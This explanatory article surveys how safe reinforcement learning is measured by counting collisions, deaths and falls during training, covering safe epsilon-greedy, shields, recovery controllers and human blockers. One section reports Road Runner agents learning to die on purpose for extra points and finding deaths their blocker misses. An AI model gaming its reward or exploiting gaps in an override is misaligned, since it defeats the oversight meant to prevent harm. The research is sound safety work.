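# Counting collisions and deaths during training as a measure of safety in learning agents

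## Learning by trial and error, and what safety during training means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called a learning agent, learns what to do by trying actions and receiving rewards. Some of those actions are bad, so the agent makes mistakes as it learns. For example, a simulated car hits a wall, a game character dies, or a walking robot falls over. Researchers can test whether a new method makes training safer by counting such events. They record every event of a kind they have declared unsafe (a failure), do the same for an agent that learns without the new safety measure (the base model), and divide the first count by the second. Researchers studying an exploration rule called safe epsilon-greedy counted deaths and collisions this way. A ratio of 0.5 means half as many failures over the same amount of training. It is harder to tell whether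 the agent is also safer, because an agent can fail less by avoiding danger, by getting better at the task in general, or by hardly doing anything.

### An agent learns to cross a road

In a simple example, an agent has to cross a busy simulated road. At each step it receives a description of the situation, called the state, which gives the agent's lane and the positions and speeds of nearby cars. It then picks one of three actions (go forward, go back or wait). The simulation advances by a fraction of a second and returns a new state and a number called the reward, which is 1 for reaching the far kerb and 0 at every other step.

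An episode is one attempt, which ends when the agent reaches the far side, a car hits it, or time runs out. The return is the total reward in the episode, which here is either 1 or 0. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy so that episodes bring higher returns. Nobody tells the agent not to step in front of cars, so it has to learn this from which of its own attempts earned a reward.

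That record covers only actions the agent has taken, so the agent has to try some whose results it does not yet know. This is called exploration. The simplest method is epsilon-greedy, in which the agent takes the action that looks best so far most of the time and, with a small probability, epsilon, acts at random.

The agent keeps taking some random actions even after it has learned which actions are safe. Say epsilon is 0.1 and the agent has learned to wait whenever a car is about to pass in front of it. At each such moment it still has a one in thirty chance of walking into the car, because it acts at random one time in ten and a random action is "forward" one time in three. If each crossing contains ten such moments, about 29% of crossings end in a collision, even though the learned rule is faultless. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008)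 makes the general point that the random component of methods like this one always leaves some chance of a damaging action. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) says that most exploration methods "are blind to the risk of actions".

### Why the learner has to fail

An agent that starts with no knowledge can't learn to avoid cars without being hit, because before the first collision nothing in its experience distinguishes a car from a painted line. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) states the general condition that without some assumption about how the world behaves, nobody can certify any policy as safe. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) supplies the missing knowledge as a cautious starting policy, built from old data or a simulator, which performs poorly but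 stays within the safety limit.

A learner may also need to fail more than once. Many common methods learn from each batch of experience and then discard it. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei pointed out that such learners, if they also have no model of their surroundings, must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

A mistake can also come before the failure it causes. Hans and colleagues built a small simulation of a gas turbine in which more fuel gives more power, but above half fuel a damaging vibration, the "humming", grows at every step. The controller can cut fuel by only 0.05 per step. By their equations, a turbine at 0.95 fuel with humming at 1 earns nearly the highest reward possible, yet even if the controller cuts fuel at every step, the fastest remedy, the humming passes the damage threshold on the fifth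 step. The equivalent on the road is moving into a gap that is already closing. An agent with no prior knowledge has no reason to suspect such a state until it has been through one, and a count of failures records the collision but not the earlier step that made it unavoidable.

Collisions in a simulator do little harm because the program can reset the agent and start again, but collisions involving a physical machine can do real damage. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a factory robot arm that has to learn to assemble widgets and begins by flailing at random, with people working nearby. A barrier would solve the problem there, but a barrier is not always possible. Ray and colleagues expected more training to move from simulators to the real world because people and other complicated surroundings are difficult to simulate.

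Agents are trained both in simulation and on real hardware. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone in simulation before moving them to the hardware, so collisions during learning broke nothing. Vignola and colleagues let a remote-controlled race car continue learning on a real track, with tyres as the obstacle, after training its first policy on recorded real drives. A hundred collisions during training would show how efficiently the method learns in the first project, but would mean paying for repairs in the second.

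### Harm while learning, and the safety of the finished policy

How much harm an agent does while learning and how safe its finished policy is are different questions. García and Fernández defined safe reinforcement learning to cover both, as learning that respects safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The "and/or" is convenient for a survey, but it makes the two easy to confuse.

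For example, suppose two agents each practise 10,000 road crossings. Agent A starts with no knowledge and explores freely. Cars hit it 900 times, nearly all of them early in training, and its finished policy has a collision once in 1,000 crossings. Agent B starts with a cautious hand-written rule and seldom departs from it. Cars hit it 200 times, spread evenly over training, and its finished policy still has a collision once in 50 crossings. B is far safer as measured by collisions during training, with 22% of A's total, but its finished policy has collisions 20 times as often as A's.

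The choice between the two agents depends on where they practised and how much they will be used, and neither figure includes this information. If A practised in a simulator, its 900 collisions harmed nobody and A is clearly the better choice. If both practised on a real road, A starts with 700 more collisions than the other agent but has 19 fewer per 1,000 crossings in use, so it takes about 37,000 crossings before A has done less harm in total.

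Real algorithms can also differ in how often they fail during training but not afterwards. In cliff walking, a standard teaching exercise, an agent has to get from one end of a cliff to the other. An algorithm called Q-learning learns the shortest route, which runs along the edge, and the random steps of epsilon-greedy exploration sometimes take it over. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, takes its own random steps into account and learns a longer route away from the edge, so it falls less often during training. When the random steps are switched off after training, neither agent falls. The difference in falls therefore came from how the agents explored, and testing only the finished policies would miss it.

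Ray and colleagues therefore recommended reporting the return and safety of the final policy, along with the cost rate over the whole of training. They wanted the cost rate to count all of the agent's actual experience, not just separate test runs. This partly built on the work of earlier groups, who had totalled how often an agent entered an undesired state during training. Ray and colleagues endorsed that practice over the alternative then in use, which was to look at learning curves and prefer the ones with fewer spikes.

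### Cost, and a limit on its average

Counting failures requires recording them separately from the reward, usually as a second signal called the cost. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated courses in which a robot moves among obstacles, the cost is by default 1 at any step where the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. For the race car, Vignola and colleagues instead set the cost to the kinetic energy lost in hitting the tyres, so that a hard crash counts more than a scrape, whereas a cost of 1 or 0 would count them equally.

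With reward and cost apart, a designer can state the task as a constrained problem. Write r for the reward at each step, c for the cost at each step, and E for the average over all the ways an episode could turn out:

maximise E[sum of r over the episode], subject to E[sum of c over the episode] ≤ d

The number d is the cost limit, the amount of cost per episode that the designer is willing to accept. OpenAI explained the appeal of setting such a limit with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer sets the fine in advance and makes it too low, the car earns more by driving recklessly. In the constrained version, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate instead, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car stays within that rate. Ray and colleagues added that the agent may learn nothing if the fine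 is too severe, and that the designer can't work out the right fine from the desired level of safety before training starts.

Stated this way, the problem concerns the final policy. Vignola and colleagues note that many methods for solving it meet the limit only once learning has converged, and may exceed it before then. Safety during training also requires every policy the agent uses, from the first episode to the last, to keep its expected cost at or below d. Wendl and colleagues call this the central issue, since an agent may perform poorly while it learns but must not be unsafe.

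Even this stronger demand limits only an average, so a single episode can exceed it. Ray and colleagues set d at 25 in episodes of 1,000 steps. A robot meets that limit exactly if it brushes against something for 25 steps in every episode, or if it has 39 clean episodes and then spends the whole fortieth jammed against an obstacle.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) has a toy problem in which the agent can go left as often as it likes, collecting one unit of reward and one unit of damage each time, or go right to end the episode. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy always goes left five times and then ends the episode. If the limit of 5 applies only to average damage, one optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Both policies have an average return of 5, but the second does no damage in a sixth of its episodes, more than 5 units in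 a third, and more than 10 in about 13%.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists a stricter condition, under which the total cost must stay within the limit with probability 1. Mestres and colleagues use an intermediate condition that limits the probability of anything unsafe happening at any point in an episode. This differs from limiting expected cost. Suppose a robot gets stuck against a wall for 500 steps in one episode out of a hundred and is safe in the rest. Its chance of an unsafe episode is only 1%, but its expected cost is 5 unsafe steps per episode. Anyone counting failures must likewise choose between counting unsafe steps and counting unsafe episodes, and the choice can change how two agents rank.

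Researchers also have to estimate the average. Vignola and colleagues estimate it by running each successive policy on separate test episodes. This shows how safe each policy was on average when the agent was using it, which is close to a record of what happened during training but not the same.

### Other meanings of "safe"

Counting failures requires someone to have first marked certain states or events as unsafe. Under the strictest definition, a safe agent never enters such a state or causes such an event. Hans and colleagues used this standard when they aimed to explore the turbine without a single damaging transition. By that standard, an agent with one collision and an agent with 900 have both failed. Counting collisions relaxes the standard so that the first agent can be rated better than the second.

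Under another definition, an agent is safe if it can always get back to where it was, so that no mistake is permanent. This definition needs no list of forbidden states, and it suits a robot that might drive into a ditch. Ray and colleagues objected that it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. For example, a robot whose job is to weld plates together cannot undo its welds.

A third family, which takes up much of García and Fernández's survey, defines safety in terms of the return itself. A policy counts as safer if its returns vary less or its worst possible return is higher. Low variance alone does not show that an agent is safe, because an agent that is hit by a car on every crossing gets a return of 0 each time and so has no variance. Ray and colleagues rejected all such measures because they mix up how well the agent does its task with how safely it does it.

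Under the last definition, agreement with human preferences, an agent is safe if it behaves as people would want. An agent that crosses the road by making drivers brake hard causes no collisions, yet most people watching would object. Supporters of this approach distrust hand-written lists of unsafe events because such lists leave things out. Critics of the constrained formulation made the same complaint about its cost signal, which somebody also has to specify. Ray and colleagues accepted that the cost signal can be wrong but replied that it need not be written by hand, since the techniques that learn a reward from people's judgements could also learn a cost.

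## A study that counts deaths and collisions relative to a base model

Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2022), in *Don't do it*, tested safe epsilon-greedy, a version of epsilon-greedy exploration in which safety rules block dangerous actions. The rules were meant to replace the person who, in an earlier method, had to watch the agent constantly and step in. The tests used video games where the player's character can die and unsafe events are easy to list. They counted how often the agent died or collided during training and compared the total with that of an agent trained without the rules.

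### Safety rules

A safety rule combines the position of an object with an action that the agent must not take when an object is there. One rule for crossing a road is

close(agent, o) ∧ N(agent, o) ∧ ¬action(up)

where o is an object, N means that the object is to the north, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". In words, if a car is close to the agent and directly above it on the screen, the agent must not go up.

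To apply the rules, a program converts the position of each object into a rough direction and distance, considering only objects in a small region around the agent. It then checks the result against the list of rules and counts an action as safe if it breaks none of them. The program needs no model of the game because it doesn't predict what will happen next. Whoever wrote the rules already knew, for example, that moving up when a car is close above can cause a collision.

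The rules for the other games are similar. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between floating platforms to build an igloo, "down" is safe only if there is a platform below. In Space Invaders, the player must move when a bullet is close. Ms. Pac-Man must keep away from ghosts, except when eating them earns extra points.

Nikonova and colleagues wrote these rules by hand and admitted that this is slow. In a short experiment, they trained a simple classifier to sort situations into safe and unsafe, and the agent that used it earned almost the same rewards as agents with hand-written rules. In a follow-up, *Efficient Open-world Reinforcement Learning via Knowledge Distillation and Autonomous Rule Discovery*, Nikonova, Xue and Renz had the agent work out the rules from its own deaths. The agent ignored any combination of situation and action that it had recorded fewer than ten times, so it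 had to die repeatedly from the same cause before a rule protected it. The driving agents in *A Rule-based Shield* can share their rules, so that one agent's mistake protects the others.

### Guided exploration and full guidance

An agent that uses ordinary epsilon-greedy sometimes acts at random and otherwise picks the action with the highest Q-value, the agent's current estimate of the future reward that follows from an action. The two variants of safe epsilon-greedy differ in how many of the agent's choices the program checks.

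Guided exploration changes only the agent's random choices and doesn't check the ones it makes by Q-value. For a random choice, the program removes every action that breaks a rule and picks at random from the rest. If every action breaks a rule, it picks at random from all of them.

Full guidance treats random choices the same way but also checks the action with the highest Q-value. If that action breaks a rule, the program replaces it with a random safe action, even if the safe actions have different Q-values.

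The difference between the variants depends on how much the agent has learned. The invented road-crossing agent from the previous section acts at random one time in ten, so it has a collision in 29% of crossings even though its learned policy is faultless. Either variant would reduce this to zero, provided the rules cover all ten dangerous moments in a crossing. If the agent's highest Q-value at one of those moments were instead for walking into the car, it would have a collision in about 95% of crossings under ordinary epsilon-greedy, 90% under guided exploration, and none under full guidance.

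### The games and the base models

The researchers used five games. Crossroad is a toy game with seven cars, in which the agent can move in four directions or stay still. It gets a reward of 1 for crossing and -1 for a collision, which ends the game. The other four are Atari 2600 games, which are commonly used to test learning agents. In Freeway, the agent also crosses a road, but it can only go up, go down or stay still, and it tries to cross as often as possible before a timer runs out. A collision in Freeway doesn't end the game, so an agent can have many in one episode. In Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders, the failure is a death.

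The two base models were Q-learning, which stores its Q-values in a table, and the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates them with a neural network and so can handle far more situations than a table could hold. The researchers trained three versions of each: the ordinary model, one with guided exploration and one with full guidance. All three DQN agents had the same network design and settings, so they were meant to differ only in how they selected actions. Training lasted 25,000 episodes.

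In Crossroad the agents received a symbolic description of the scene, and in the Atari games they read the console's memory, so they didn't have to recognise objects on a screen. A software package extracted the objects' positions from that memory for the rules. A delivery robot, one of the researchers' examples, would have to find obstacles with cameras or other sensors, and a rule can't prevent a collision with something the sensors have missed.

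### Fewer failures in all five games

The study's measure of safety is the failure ratio, which is the tested method's failures divided by the base model's over the same training.

In an invented example, ordinary DQN dies 10,000 times during training, DQN with guided exploration 7,000 times, and DQN with full guidance 4,000 times. Their failure ratios are 1, 0.7 and 0.4. Counts of 50, 35 and 20 would give the same ratios, but full guidance would then have only 30 fewer deaths than the base model, instead of 6,000 fewer. Nikonova and colleagues plotted only the ratios, without the counts or the number of steps over which the failures happened.

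Both variants had fewer failures than the base model in every game, but the reduction was smaller in some games, such as Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers suggested that their rules were too short-sighted for that game, where a player has to plan several steps ahead to avoid being trapped by ghosts.

The unit of comparison may be another reason. A game of Ms. Pac-Man normally lasts until the player runs out of lives, so two agents that play the same number of games lose about the same number of lives, however well they play. If the researchers compared deaths over equal numbers of games, the ratio would stay close to 1 even with excellent rules. The figure's caption doesn't give the unit. Freeway doesn't have this problem, because its timer gives every agent the same time in which to collide.

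The figure supports the conclusion that these agents had fewer recorded failures in these five games while these rules were in force. It doesn't show that the agents learned to be cautious. Under full guidance, an agent whose highest Q-value is always for walking into traffic can still have a low count, because the program replaces the action each time. The agent learns from the replacement action and doesn't experience the result of the blocked one. Guided exploration leaves the agent's own choices unchecked, so its failures late in training, when DQN agents usually explore little, would be better evidence of what it has learned. But the figure combines early and late failures in one total.

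In their follow-up, Nikonova and colleagues wrote that blocking unsafe actions doesn't stop an agent from taking them "once the safeguard is removed". They therefore added a second training signal that pushes the agent's own policy away from actions the rules forbid. In the *CBF-RL* (2025) experiments, policies trained with only a safety filter, which corrects dangerous actions, performed well with the filter on and much worse without it. Policies trained with both the filter and a reward for safety could still reach their goal without the filter.

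Some later work on overrides has put less weight on counting failures. *Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also used fixed rules to replace unsafe actions in Atari games. It measured how long agents lasted before a first violation in one game, Seaquest, but compared safety methods across five games by average score. A higher score may come from fewer deaths or from collecting more points per life.

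### Higher scores in the same games

Nikonova and colleagues also reported the maximum reward each DQN agent reached, along with the scores of an agent that acts at random and of human players.

| Game | Random | DQN | DQN with guided exploration | DQN with full guidance | Human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crossroad | -1.0 | -0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Freeway | 0 | 27.3 | 28.9 | 30.5 | 29.6 |
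| Frostbite | 65.2 | 358.0 | 490.0 | 470.0 | 4,334.7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 2,780.0 | 3,558.0 | 3,820.0 | 6,951.6 |
| Space Invaders | 148.0 | 1,155.0 | 1,470.0 | 1,670.0 | 1,668.7 |

Both variants beat ordinary DQN in every game. With full guidance, the score was about 37% higher in Ms. Pac-Man and 45% higher in Space Invaders. The guided agents also needed fewer episodes to match the base model's best performance. The researchers think this is because the rules leave the agent with fewer actions to explore, so it spends less of its training on unproductive moves. In Frostbite, however, even the better variant still scored only about a ninth of the human figure.

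In Crossroad, ordinary DQN's best score was -0.8. One game gives 1, 0 or -1, so this score has to be an average over several games, and an agent with that average collides in at least 80% of them. The researchers say that DQN failed to learn the game in 25,000 episodes, while both guided agents did better than its best from the first episode. A low failure ratio for DQN in Crossroad is therefore measured against an agent that never learned to cross the road.

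Nikonova and colleagues chose all five games because an agent has to stay safe to play them well, and they suggested that this partly explains the higher scores. They accepted that in principle an agent might need to do something unsafe to get the highest possible reward, and said they put safety first. Their results can't show how much reward an agent would lose by following the rules in a task like that.

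### A penalty for collisions

The researchers considered the alternative of giving the agent a negative reward whenever it collides. Their main objection was that the agent learns from a penalty only after it has collided, while a rule can prevent even the first collision.

They tested the idea in Crossroad, changing the game so that crossing earned 1 and everything else, including a collision, earned 0. One DQN agent also received a negative reward for each collision. It did no better than the two guided agents or ordinary DQN.

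This is weak evidence about safety. It comes from one game, and the researchers compared average rewards, not collisions, so the result doesn't show whether the penalty made collisions less frequent. The agent with the penalty also closely resembled the base model in the main Crossroad experiment, which already received -1 for a collision and failed to learn. A penalty might work better with a learner that can master the game.

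### Failures that a one-step rule can't prevent

Even with full guidance, the agents died and collided. Nikonova and colleagues attribute this mainly to rules that cover only the next step. In Freeway, for example, an agent can reach a position where it has no time or no way to avoid a car, so a collision is certain even if the rules forbid every available action.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call a state irrecoverable if it isn't itself a failure but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. Their example is a car that hasn't yet hit a pedestrian but is too close and moving too fast to stop. Hans and colleagues' gas turbine could also reach such a state.

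An invented example shows why a one-step rule fails here. A car moves 5 cells per step, and braking reduces its speed by 1 before each move. Under full braking it covers 4, 3, 2 and then 1 cell, so it needs 10 clear cells to stop. A pedestrian is standing 8 cells ahead, and a rule orders the car to brake when someone is in the next cell. Even if the driver is already braking, the car covers 7 cells in two steps before the rule applies, and its next move is at least 2 cells, so it hits the pedestrian. To prevent the collision, the rule would have had to take effect when the pedestrian was at least 11 cells away.

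Thomas and colleagues assume that a failure follows within a fixed number of steps after the agent enters an irrecoverable state. A planner that can predict accurately that far ahead can avoid the state. For the car, the planner only has to look ahead as far as the time it takes to stop, but it needs a model of how the car moves, which the one-step rules were designed not to require.

Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, used an Atari emulator as an exact model of the game. Before each move, they simulated possible futures and blocked any action that had no safe continuation within a set number of steps. They applied this to agents that had already finished training. Looking five steps ahead was enough to remove failures that always have a recent cause, such as a gun that overheats because the player has just fired too often. It was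 not enough in Bowling, where the player throws the ball hundreds of frames before it misses all the pins. Looking further ahead quickly requires much more computation. With three actions to choose from, there are up to 243 possible sequences over five steps and 59,049 over ten.

The count also depends on what the override does when no action is safe. In that case, safe epsilon-greedy picks at random from all the actions. This makes no difference if a collision is certain, but rules are crude, and one forbidden action may be far more dangerous than another. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no rule with a calculated risk, which is the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes a given action and then behaves as safely as possible. In one example, the program calculates risk over the next 15 steps and allows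 only actions with a risk of at most 5%. If no action qualifies, it allows the least risky ones. The designer has to supply a model of the environment, including its probabilities, which takes far more work than writing a rule about nearby cars.

An agent can also learn the model as it plays. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) describes an override that used a learned model to estimate danger 30 steps ahead, or about two seconds of play. If the risk was too high, a second policy trained only to avoid violations took over. In the two games with printed counts, violations over 40 million frames fell from 11,726 to 8,579 in the shooting game Assault and from 15,697 to 4,889 in Seaquest, which gives failure ratios of about 0.73 and 0.31. Each agent was trained only once, so chance may account for part of the difference. The best score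 rose from 34,753 to 57,504 in Assault but fell from 11,400 to 7,040 in Seaquest, the game with the larger reduction in violations.

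## Failures prevented by an override, and what the agent has learned

An override is a rule, a person or a second controller that replaces an agent's chosen action with a safer one. Counting failures while an override is on measures the agent and the override together, as with the rules in safe epsilon-greedy. A reckless agent with a perfect override can therefore have the same count of zero as a careful agent whose override is useless.

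Researchers can separate what the agent has learned from what its override prevents by keeping three counts. The first is realised failures, which happen during training. The second is attempted failures, which are actions that would have caused a failure if the override had not replaced them. The third is how often the agent fails with the override switched off.

Suppose the agent from the road-crossing example meets ten dangerous moments in each crossing and, at each one, has a one in ten chance of choosing to walk into a car. A perfect override blocks every such choice. Over 1,000 crossings, the agent has no realised failures and about 1,000 attempted failures. If someone then switches the override off for another 1,000 crossings, about 650 of them end in a collision. This is lower than the number of attempts because a collision ends the crossing, whereas after a blocked action the agent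 continues and can make the same mistake again.

### A ship that had no collisions in training

In *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (2023), Vaaler, Husa and colleagues trained an agent to steer a simulated model ship along a path with obstacles. The agent learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that changes the policy in small steps. The override, called a predictive safety filter, predicted the ship's movement over the next 25 seconds. If the agent's action would have led to an unavoidable collision, the filter made the smallest change to the action that kept the ship safe.

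The agent with the filter had no collisions in a million training steps among stationary obstacles. An agent without it crashed in about 40% of its episodes during the first 200,000 steps. The failure ratio is therefore 0, the best possible result.

The researchers then checked whether agents trained with the filter learn to avoid obstacles themselves. They trained several agents with the filter on, each with different reward penalties, and tested each in 100 random scenarios with the filter off.

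| Penalty during training | Test episodes without a collision, filter off |
| --- | --- |
| None of those below | 23% |
| For being corrected by the filter | 94% |
| For getting close to obstacles | 99% |
| Both | 99% |

These agents can't learn from an ordinary collision penalty, because the filter prevents the collisions that would trigger it. Without some other penalty, an agent has little reason to steer away from an obstacle and can leave the filter to do it at the last moment. The agent trained without a filter crashed many times while learning, but it avoided collisions in 98% of its own tests among stationary obstacles. It was much safer alone than the agent in the table's first row.

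### A person as the override

In the earlier *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) used a person as the override and then trained a program to replace the person. They wanted an agent to learn without a single catastrophe, meaning an action that the person in charge considers unacceptable even at the start of training. For example, a car learning to drive may go too slowly but must never hit a pedestrian.

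Deaths in a video game harm no one, so the researchers chose one outcome in each of three Atari games to treat as a catastrophe. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the ordinary game. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot the barriers that protect it. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases the player, it must not die on the first level. Changing the agent's action at the last moment can prevent each of these, so the person watching didn't need to be good at the games.

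For the first 4.5 hours of training, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty each time. A neural network, the blocker, then learned from these decisions and took over for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed. The researchers cared much more about missed catastrophes than about false alarms, so they set the blocker to step in even when it was unsure.

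Without oversight, agents had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When a person and then the blocker oversaw them, they had none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001, a failure ratio of 0.02. The aim was zero deaths, but at the lower rate an agent still dies about 1,000 times in ten million frames.

The researchers also used the Pong blocker on other agents, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The blocker stopped every catastrophe by this agent too, so an agent trained to seek out catastrophes had the same count, zero, as an agent trained to avoid them.

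### Why a penalty did not stop the failures

Saunders and colleagues compared blocking with a penalty alone. After the first phase, nobody blocked the penalty-only agents, but they still lost reward for each catastrophe. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the maximum reward for an episode, so nothing an agent gained from a catastrophe could make up for it. These agents had far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but they kept having them in all three games.

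The Pong agent under the blocker had mastered the game but still attempted a catastrophe about once every 80 episodes. One possible cause was that it chose its actions at random according to learned probabilities, and another was that its policy kept changing as it learned. The researchers tested the agent with each of these switched on and off.

| How the agent chose its actions | Attempts per episode, still learning | Attempts per episode, learning switched off |
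| --- | --- | --- |
| At random, by its learned probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

When the agent stopped making random choices but kept learning, it attempted catastrophic actions more often. Switching off learning reduced the attempts in both rows. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the agent was forgetting. Once it avoids the forbidden zone, its new experience no longer includes the penalty, and other changes to its network can undo what it has learned. It then has to try the catastrophic action again to relearn that the action is bad. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking such an action varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

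The zero in the table therefore applies to a policy that no longer changes. An agent that keeps learning after it goes into use may start to fail again, and a test with learning switched off would not predict this. The test result could also depend on when the researchers froze the policy, since the same agent was much more dangerous at some times than at others.

### An agent that earned more by dying

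In Road Runner, an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment on the first level, because it then repeats part of that level instead of moving on to the harder second level, where it would earn less. Agents that learn to play the game are known to discover this and begin to die on purpose.

A perfect blocker would prevent every death on the first level, so the agent could no longer gain extra points by dying there. But the agent keeps trying new things, and if it finds a way of dying that the blocker doesn't recognise, it learns from the extra points to die that way again. An early version of the blocker later missed some deaths for this reason, and the researchers had to correct its training data.

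An agent that gains from failures is in effect searching for gaps in its override, so a low count early in training is weak evidence about what will happen later. Counting attempted failures doesn't give a reliable warning either if the override is what detects them, because any it doesn't recognise are left out of the count.

### A recovery controller for simulated robots

The overrides above correct one action at a time, but a robot that is losing its balance may need help for longer. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) used a separate recovery controller that takes over when the robot leaves a safe region and tries to return it to a stable upright position. The designers define the region by the height and tilt of the robot's body. The region starts small and grows during training, gradually giving the agent more freedom.

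They compared SafeExplorer with PPO without a recovery controller on three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in two dimensions; Ant, which has four legs; and a model of the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. Over ten seeds per robot, the average number of falls was 3,899 with PPO and 15 with SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah (255 times fewer), 37,600 and 866 on Ant (43 times fewer), and 17,458 and 830 on Go1 (21 times fewer). SafeExplorer also matched or exceeded PPO's reward.

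The controller intervened far more often than the robot would have fallen without it. In one HalfCheetah run, the robot left the safe region 80,546 times. The designers had drawn that region conservatively, so the agent could often have regained its balance alone. A count of interventions is therefore a poor estimate of the failures the controller prevented, unless someone checks what would have happened without them.

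The study included two comparisons that help separate the agent's contribution from the controller's. In one, Daneshmand and colleagues kept the same recovery controller and safe region but changed the learning method to an adapted version of Recovery RL, an earlier method. On Ant, this version averaged 51,987 falls, more than PPO had without any help.

The methods differ in what the agent learns from the steps that the controller takes. The adapted Recovery RL treats the results of those steps as if the agent's own proposed actions had caused them. SafeExplorer leaves the steps out when it works out how to improve the agent's choices, but it separately trains the agent to copy the controller's actions, using only recoveries that succeeded. Without this copying, SafeExplorer averaged 35,481 falls on Ant, so the controller alone can't explain the low count.

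The other comparison used a two-legged robot called Walker2D and kept the learning method the same while changing the controller. The researchers first measured how often each controller could save the robot from positions where it would almost certainly fall without help.

| Recovery controller | Falls during training |
| --- | --- |
| None (PPO) | 37,954 |
| Saves 97% of dangerous positions | 9,634 |
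| Saves 72% | 120,080 |
| Saves 58% | 115,608 |

The best controller reduced falls by a factor of about four, although the reward was 25% lower than PPO's. With either of the weaker controllers, the robot fell about three times as often as with no controller and learned almost nothing, even though one of them saves the robot in 72% of dangerous positions.

### The same robots with the recovery controller off

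Daneshmand and colleagues also tested the finished policies without the recovery controller. The table gives the average number of falls during these tests.

| Robot | PPO | SafeExplorer | PPO's falls divided by SafeExplorer's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 232 | 52 | 4.5 |
| Ant | 939 | 90 | 10.4 |
| Go1 | 1,113 | 912 | 1.2 |

The HalfCheetah and Ant policies were trained with a wider safe region than in the main experiment. During that training, SafeExplorer had about 34 times fewer falls than PPO on HalfCheetah and 32 times fewer on Ant. Without the controller, its advantage over PPO was smaller but still large, so the agents had learned a good deal about staying upright.

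The Go1 policies were trained with a safe region close to the one in the main experiment, where SafeExplorer had 21 times fewer falls. With the controller off, this advantage almost disappeared. The agent still earned more reward than PPO (4,821 against 3,555), so it had learned to do the task better without becoming much less likely to fall.

With the main experiment's settings, SafeExplorer's agents ran without the controller at the end of training and fell in none of their HalfCheetah episodes, 12% of their Ant episodes and 39% of their Go1 episodes. By then the controller had almost stopped intervening on HalfCheetah and Ant, but it was still acting in about 5% of steps on Go1. How often it intervened late in training was therefore a useful sign of how well the agents would do without it.

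Daneshmand and colleagues intend the controller to stay on after training. If it does, the joint count for the agent and controller is the right one for judging how safe the robot will be. The test without the controller shows what to expect if the controller breaks or someone removes it. On Go1, the robot will then fall almost as often as one trained by PPO.

### Falls before success

Total falls also depend on how long training continues. An agent that learns quickly and one that learns slowly may have the same total over eight million steps, even though an engineer could have stopped training the first much earlier. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore also used falls-to-success, the number of falls before the agent first does the task well enough.

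The researchers set a reward threshold for each robot and tracked a moving average of the reward during training. They counted a robot as successful once this average had stayed at or above the threshold for a set period, about 5% of the run, so that a single lucky stretch would not count. They repeated the calculation with seven thresholds per robot because the choice of threshold can change the ranking.

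Some seeds never reach the threshold, so their falls before success can't be counted. Daneshmand and colleagues treated these seeds as unfinished. They rejected using the total falls from the whole run, because an agent that never learned the task and never fell would then score zero, the best possible. They averaged falls-to-success over the seeds that succeeded and reported how many did. When comparing all seeds, they used an unsuccessful seed's falls only as a lower limit on the number it would have had before succeeding.

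On Ant, SafeExplorer reached the main threshold in all ten seeds, after about 24 falls. None of the five other methods in the main comparison reached it in any seed. On Go1, SafeExplorer again succeeded in all ten, after about 154 falls, while PPO succeeded in five. On HalfCheetah, SafeExplorer reached the main threshold in only three seeds. At the lowest threshold, two methods without a recovery controller succeeded after about one fall, compared with eight for SafeExplorer.

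The average number of falls before success is misleading without the number of successful seeds. Suppose one method succeeds in one seed out of ten, after 5 falls, and another succeeds in all ten, after 30 falls each. The first has the lower average, but an engineer who used it would usually end up with a robot that can't do the task.

Falls-to-success also leaves out falls that happen after the agent reaches the threshold. On Ant, SafeExplorer averaged 866 falls over all of training, so most of them came after the agent had succeeded. This omission matters only if the robot has to keep learning past that point. Success also depends partly on the override, because the recovery controller is on while the researchers measure the reward. An agent can therefore count as successful before it can do the task alone.

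### Which failures to charge to a method

SafeExplorer's count begins when the agent starts to learn its task, so it leaves out the recovery controller's earlier training, in which the robot started from awkward positions and often fell. Daneshmand and colleagues counted these falls as well and worked out how much they changed the result.

| | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls while training the recovery controller | 168 | 17,723 | 5,469 |
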